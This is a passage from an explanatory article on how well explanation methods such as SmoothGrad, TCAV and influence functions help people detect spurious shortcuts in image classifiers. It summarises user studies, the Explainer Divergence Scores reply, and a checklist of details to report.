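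They tested four gradient methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), a method called TCAV that measures sensitivity to concepts the user defines, and influence functions, which rank the training examples that most affected a prediction. They did not test LIME or KernelSHAP.

Heatmaps from the gradient methods were compared using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. On hand X-rays with the tag, the spurious model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. With the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The methods could therefore show a visible signal in images that contained it, but not a diffuse one.

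They also produced false alarms. When a normal model classified dog photographs that contained the tag, its heatmaps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, although the tag hardly ever changed the model's predictions. This is another reason to follow a high rank with a replacement test.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

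| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received the warning and used TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without the warning, explanations lowered that model's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is a neutral rating, and influence functions lowered the normal model's rating just as much.

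Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes, then trained a classifier to identify which kind of model had produced a given explanation. Guessing would be right half the time. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98.7% on the other. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with images that lacked the signal and came from unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing unusual.

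They also criticised the similarity scores. In a test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure of how well an explanation reveals a known signal, and a perfect explanation scored 1. This weakens the heatmap results but doesn't affect the user study. The classifier is also impractical for an audit, because it learned from 140 models already labelled as spurious or normal for that particular signal, whereas an auditor has one model and doesn't know the signal.

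Earlier user studies that Adebayo and colleagues review also found limited benefits. In one, people struggled to spot the mistakes of a linear model of house prices even though they could see its coefficients, the same kind of information LIME provides. In another, heatmaps helped people no more than similar training images did. More recent work mostly tries to depend less on human inspection. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* automates the search by comparing how strongly an image model links two concepts internally to how often those concepts occur together. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

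No one seems to have repeated the blinded study with LIME or with pooled rankings. Pooling might help because it gives people a short list of specific words to test, which puts them in a position closer to that of the participants who were warned. But SmoothGrad, the only heatmap method in the warned group, still did not lead people to reject the spurious model, so the replacement test is still necessary even with a list of candidates.

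### What to report

A reader can judge a search, especially one that found nothing, only if the report includes the following:

- The sample size N for each input, along with the software and its version. The two values that Eshuijs and colleagues give, 1,000 and 3,000, imply standard errors that differ by a factor of 1.7.
- The number of random seeds, and whether the scores come from one run or an average.
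- The masking method, meaning what replaces a removed word or superpixel. For KernelSHAP, this includes the number of background rows and how the analyst chose them.
- The kernel width and the distance measure.
- The ranking stability at the reported N, with the value of k and the agreement expected by chance.
- The number of inputs, where they came from and how the analyst selected them.
- The rarest shortcut that the search could have found. As a rough guide, a random sample of m inputs has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a shortcut that occurs in a share 3/m of inputs. With 100 inputs, a shortcut that occurs in fewer than 3% of them could easily have been absent from the sample.
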